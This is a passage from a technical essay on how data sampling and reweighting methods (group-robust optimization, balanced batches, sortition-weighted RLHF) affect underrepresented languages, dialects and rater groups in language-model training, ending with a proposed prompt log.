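L_g is the average loss of group g, and the weights q_g are never negative and add up to 1. Taking the maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. That makes training unstable, so most methods use a smoother rule that sets q_g in proportion to e^(ηL_g), where η controls how sharply the weights differ. If the only groups are English with a loss of 0.4 and Hausa with a loss of 1.2, and η is 1, Hausa gets 69 percent of the weight whatever its share of the pool.

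Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to GRPO in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*. Their groups are ten bands of difficulty, based on how often the model has recently solved a problem at least once in eight attempts. The trainer keeps a running average of the loss in each band and turns it into a weight. It multiplies the advantage of every rollout in the band by that weight, up to a limit of 15, but doesn't draw any prompts more often.

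Three Qwen3 models were trained on about 14,000 English mathematics problems. The share of test problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 50.7 to 55.7 percent for the smallest model, from 56.3 to 63.7 percent for the middle one and from 62.0 to 67.6 percent for the largest. These gains are substantial, but they come from the best checkpoint of each run.

Protecting difficulty bands doesn't necessarily protect a language. Suppose the lowest band holds 900 English competition problems and 100 simple Hausa questions. All 1,000 get the same weight, so Hausa still makes up a tenth of the band, and the band's loss could fall because the model improves on the English problems but not on the Hausa questions. Similarly, a group of users gets no extra weight if its requests are spread over the bands in the same proportions as everyone else's.

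Weights also help least in the lowest band. At its upper edge, the model has a 10 percent chance of solving a problem at least once in eight attempts, which means a pass rate of about 1.3 percent per attempt. Panaganti and colleagues normally used four rollouts per prompt, so at that pass rate about 95 percent of groups would have identical rewards and give no update, whatever their weight. For the smallest model, about 45 percent of the training problems were still in the lowest band at the end of training.

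The loss may not measure difficulty well. GRPO's advantages on each prompt add up to zero, so the average loss, as the paper defines it, stays close to zero on both easy and hard prompts until the model has moved away from the version that generated the rollouts. This might help explain why the weights tended to be higher for the middle and upper bands than for the problems the model never solved.

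Panaganti and colleagues also tested a version that moves rollouts between bands while keeping the total fixed, and it improved scores by similar amounts. In theory, the best number of rollouts for a band is proportional to the square root of its variance. If p(1 − p) stands in for the variance in the English and Hausa example, an average of eight rollouts per prompt gives each English prompt about 8.6 and each Hausa prompt about 2.4. Xiong and colleagues' rule does the opposite and would give the Hausa prompt 40.

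Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, compared ordinary DPO on preference data with a version that only reweights groups, defined as six clusters of similar examples. On a small Qwen model, reweighting lowered average accuracy from 86.9 to 84.9 percent and worst-group accuracy from 77.8 to 77.3 percent. When the mix of groups changed between training and testing, reweighting raised worst-group accuracy by 0.6 points on the Qwen model and barely changed it on a small Llama model. The full method, which also guards against altered prompts and wrong preference labels, raised the Qwen model's worst-group accuracy to 85.1 percent on the original test, so most of the benefit came from the other protections or from combining them.

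*APPA* (2026) sets each group's weight from its past rewards and keeps every weight above zero. A gap of 0.2 between two groups' past rewards would make one weight about seven times the other. This sensitivity could be a problem across languages, because a reward model's average scores may not be comparable from one language to another.

### Dialects in a safety filter

The clearest evidence on how much data a small group needs comes from filters that block harmful requests to image generators. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) studies the "dialect penalty", the change in a filter's behavior when the same request is written in a dialect. GPT-5.4 rewrote 4,616 standard English prompts in African American, Chicano, Singaporean, Indian and Jamaican English. One existing filter wrongly blocked 15.6 percent of harmless prompts in standard English, 43.8 percent in Chicano English and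 8.0 percent in Jamaican English.

The researchers then retrained that filter on mixes with different shares of the dialects, keeping the total number of examples fixed. They compared ordinary training with two remedies. One fills every batch with equal numbers of prompts from 12 groups (six varieties of English, each with harmful and harmless prompts). The other uses the same balanced batches and gives more weight to the group on which the filter performs worst.

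| Share of training data in the five dialects | Training method | Gap in false alarms | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Ordinary | 11.5 points | 68.2% |
| 0.5% | Ordinary | 5.2 points | 84.6% |
| 0.5% | Balanced batches | 3.0 points | 90.8% |
| 0.5% | Balanced batches and group-robust loss | 2.9 points | 91.5% |
| 1% | Ordinary | 0.1 points | 99.5% |
| 83% (equal shares of all six varieties) | Ordinary | 0.0 points | Over 99.9% |

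*Averages of ten runs, from Kim and colleagues. The gap is the average difference between each dialect and standard English.*

The penalty almost disappeared once the dialects made up 1 percent of the data. Judging by the size of the dataset, that is roughly 40 examples, or about eight per dialect. Guaranteeing dialects even a very small share of the data might therefore prevent most of the penalty.

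The task was unusually easy, however. The harmful prompts came from a safety benchmark and the harmless ones from photo captions, so the filter could probably tell them apart by style. Learning to detect scams in Hausa messages should take many more examples.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the balanced batches produced most of the improvement and that the group-robust loss added little. The second claim is well supported, since the two methods gave nearly the same results. The first is less certain because the gap's standard deviation between runs was 6 to 7 points at the 0.5 percent level, so an improvement from 5.2 to 3.0 could be chance.

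### Choosing and weighting raters

A preference dataset can also underrepresent people by giving their judgments too little influence. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) addressed this with the method citizens' assemblies use to choose members, a lottery that keeps the group representative. They applied it to the raters in PRISM, with American adults as the target population.

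Each panel of 145 raters had to meet quotas for age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status to within 10 percent. Among all lotteries over such panels, an algorithm chose the one that gives the rater least likely to be selected the highest possible chance. Each rater i therefore has a known inclusion probability, π_i.

The researchers used the lottery in two ways. The Hard Panel method draws one panel and trains only on its members' judgments. The Soft Panel method keeps every rater but weights each one by π_i:

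loss = (1 / 145) × Σ π_i L_i

L_i is the average loss on rater i's comparisons, so someone who made 200 comparisons counts no more than someone who made 20. Suppose the pool has 60 raters over 65 and 1,334 others, and the quotas reserve 30 places for the older group and leave 115 for everyone else. Each older rater has an inclusion probability of 0.5 and each of the others has 0.086, so an older rater counts nearly six times as much. This method multiplies by the inclusion probability because it uses that probability as the measure of how much a rater should count, whereas the Horvitz–Thompson correction divides by it.

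Sana and colleagues trained Llama models with DPO and asked them 3,000 questions based on 75 principles that about 1,000 American adults had helped write. GPT-5.2 ranked the answers by how well they followed the principles. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the Soft Panel version beat the version trained on all of PRISM in 52.0 percent of comparisons, and the Hard Panel version beat it in 61.8 percent. The Hard Panel version also beat a version trained on PRISM's own representative American sample in 57.6 percent of comparisons.

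The Soft Panel loss equals the average Hard Panel loss over all possible panels, so representation alone can't explain why the Hard Panel model did so much better. The researchers drew only one panel, which may have been a lucky one. They also trained every version for the same number of steps, which meant using each comparison about 20 times for the Hard Panel model and twice for the model trained on all of PRISM. When they shortened the training so that the models changed by similar amounts, the order stayed the same and the gaps shrank a little. A model trained on 145 randomly chosen raters would help show how much the quotas contributed, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

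The panel's quotas matched the makeup of American adults, but only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States, and 27 were in the United Kingdom. Each quota also covered only one attribute, so the panel could have the right numbers of older people and Black people but no older Black people.

PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so reweighting the raters changes the mix of topics somewhat. It can't add requests that no participant wrote, such as a question in Hausa.

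### Labels, repetition, noise and averages

Most of these remedies require knowing which group a prompt or rater belongs to. Even with language, which seems easy to identify, small errors matter when the language is rare. Suppose a pool of a million prompts includes 1,000 in Hausa, and a language detector finds all of them but also labels 0.1 percent of the other prompts as Hausa. Nearly half of the prompts labeled Hausa, and nearly half of any quota filled from them, would then be in another language. Cultural markers like those Sahu and colleagues added are even noisier.

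Some methods don't need group labels. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020) trains a second model to find regions of the data where the first one makes many errors, and gives those regions more weight. It improved results for the worst-off groups on three datasets, but worked less well when the training labels were noisy. Pandia and colleagues tested another method, coverage-based selection, which can miss a small language if it is grouped into a larger cluster.

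Balanced batches and quotas also make the trainer repeat rare prompts. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with 0.5 percent dialect data, the balanced batches used each dialect example about 1,000 times as often as each standard one. A 5 percent quota for Hausa in batches of 512 prompts would require about 12,800 draws over 500 steps, so a trainer with only 200 Hausa prompts would use each one about 64 times. Repetition is less harmful in reinforcement learning than in fine-tuning, because the model writes new responses each time, but it still can't learn from those 200 prompts about requests they don't cover.

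Noise is a more serious problem for group-robust training. Suppose the recorded preference is right 95 percent of the time in English and 55 percent of the time in Hausa. Even a perfect model can't predict random errors, so its average loss can't fall below about 0.20 in English and 0.69 in Hausa. The method would treat Hausa as the worst-off group for the whole run and keep giving it extra weight even when only noise remained to learn. Panaganti and colleagues list sensitivity to reward noise among their method's limitations. A developer should probably check a sample of the Hausa labels before giving them more weight.

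Small groups are also hard to learn from reliably. In Jian and Yang's analysis, the error bound shrinks with the fourth root of the smallest group's size, so halving it would take 16 times as many examples from that group.

Average performance may also fall, as it did for Jian and Yang's Qwen model, although in Kim and colleagues' experiment it improved along with the worst group's. A modest loss in English might be acceptable in exchange for a large gain in Hausa, but it's harder to justify when the worst-off group doesn't gain.

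### A log of the prompts that train the model

Before choosing a remedy, a developer needs to know whether its sampler neglects anyone and at what point. The necessary record is fairly simple. For each group, it would count the prompts offered to the sampler, the prompts selected for rollouts and the prompts that contributed to at least one update. Here is an invented example:

| | English | Hindi | Hausa |
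|---|---|---|---|
| Offered | 80,000 | 4,000 | 400 |
| Selected at least once | 40,000 | 2,000 | 40 |
| Contributed at least once | 36,000 | 400 | 36 |
| Contributed, as a share of those offered | 45% | 10% | 9% |

Hindi and Hausa prompts have almost the same chance of contributing to training, but for different reasons. The sampler selects Hindi prompts as readily as English ones, but most of the Hindi prompts then produce identical rewards across rollouts. More rollouts or better example answers might fix that. Hausa prompts usually contribute when selected, but the sampler rarely selects them, so a minimum sampling rate or an exploration bonus would make more sense. Only 400 Hausa prompts are available, and a developer would need to compare that number with the population it wants to serve.

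Prompts that are counted equally can still differ greatly in how much they affect training, so the log should record how many times each prompt contributed and the size of its updates, including any weights. It should also list each permanently removed prompt and the reason it was removed.

For harmful requests, the log should have separate counts of unanimous refusals and unanimous compliance, because a sampler may skip both but only compliance is a failure.

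Labels for age, disability or dialect would have to come from volunteers, and the log should show each attribute separately. *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* (2026), which trains models to reproduce survey answers, uses one attribute at a time because combining them leaves too few people for reliable estimates.

The log would take little storage, about 5 million rows for a run of 10,000 steps with 512 selected prompts per step. To find out whether the adaptive rule caused a gap, the developer would also need a log from uniform sampling on the same pool with the same number of rollouts, ideally from more than one run.
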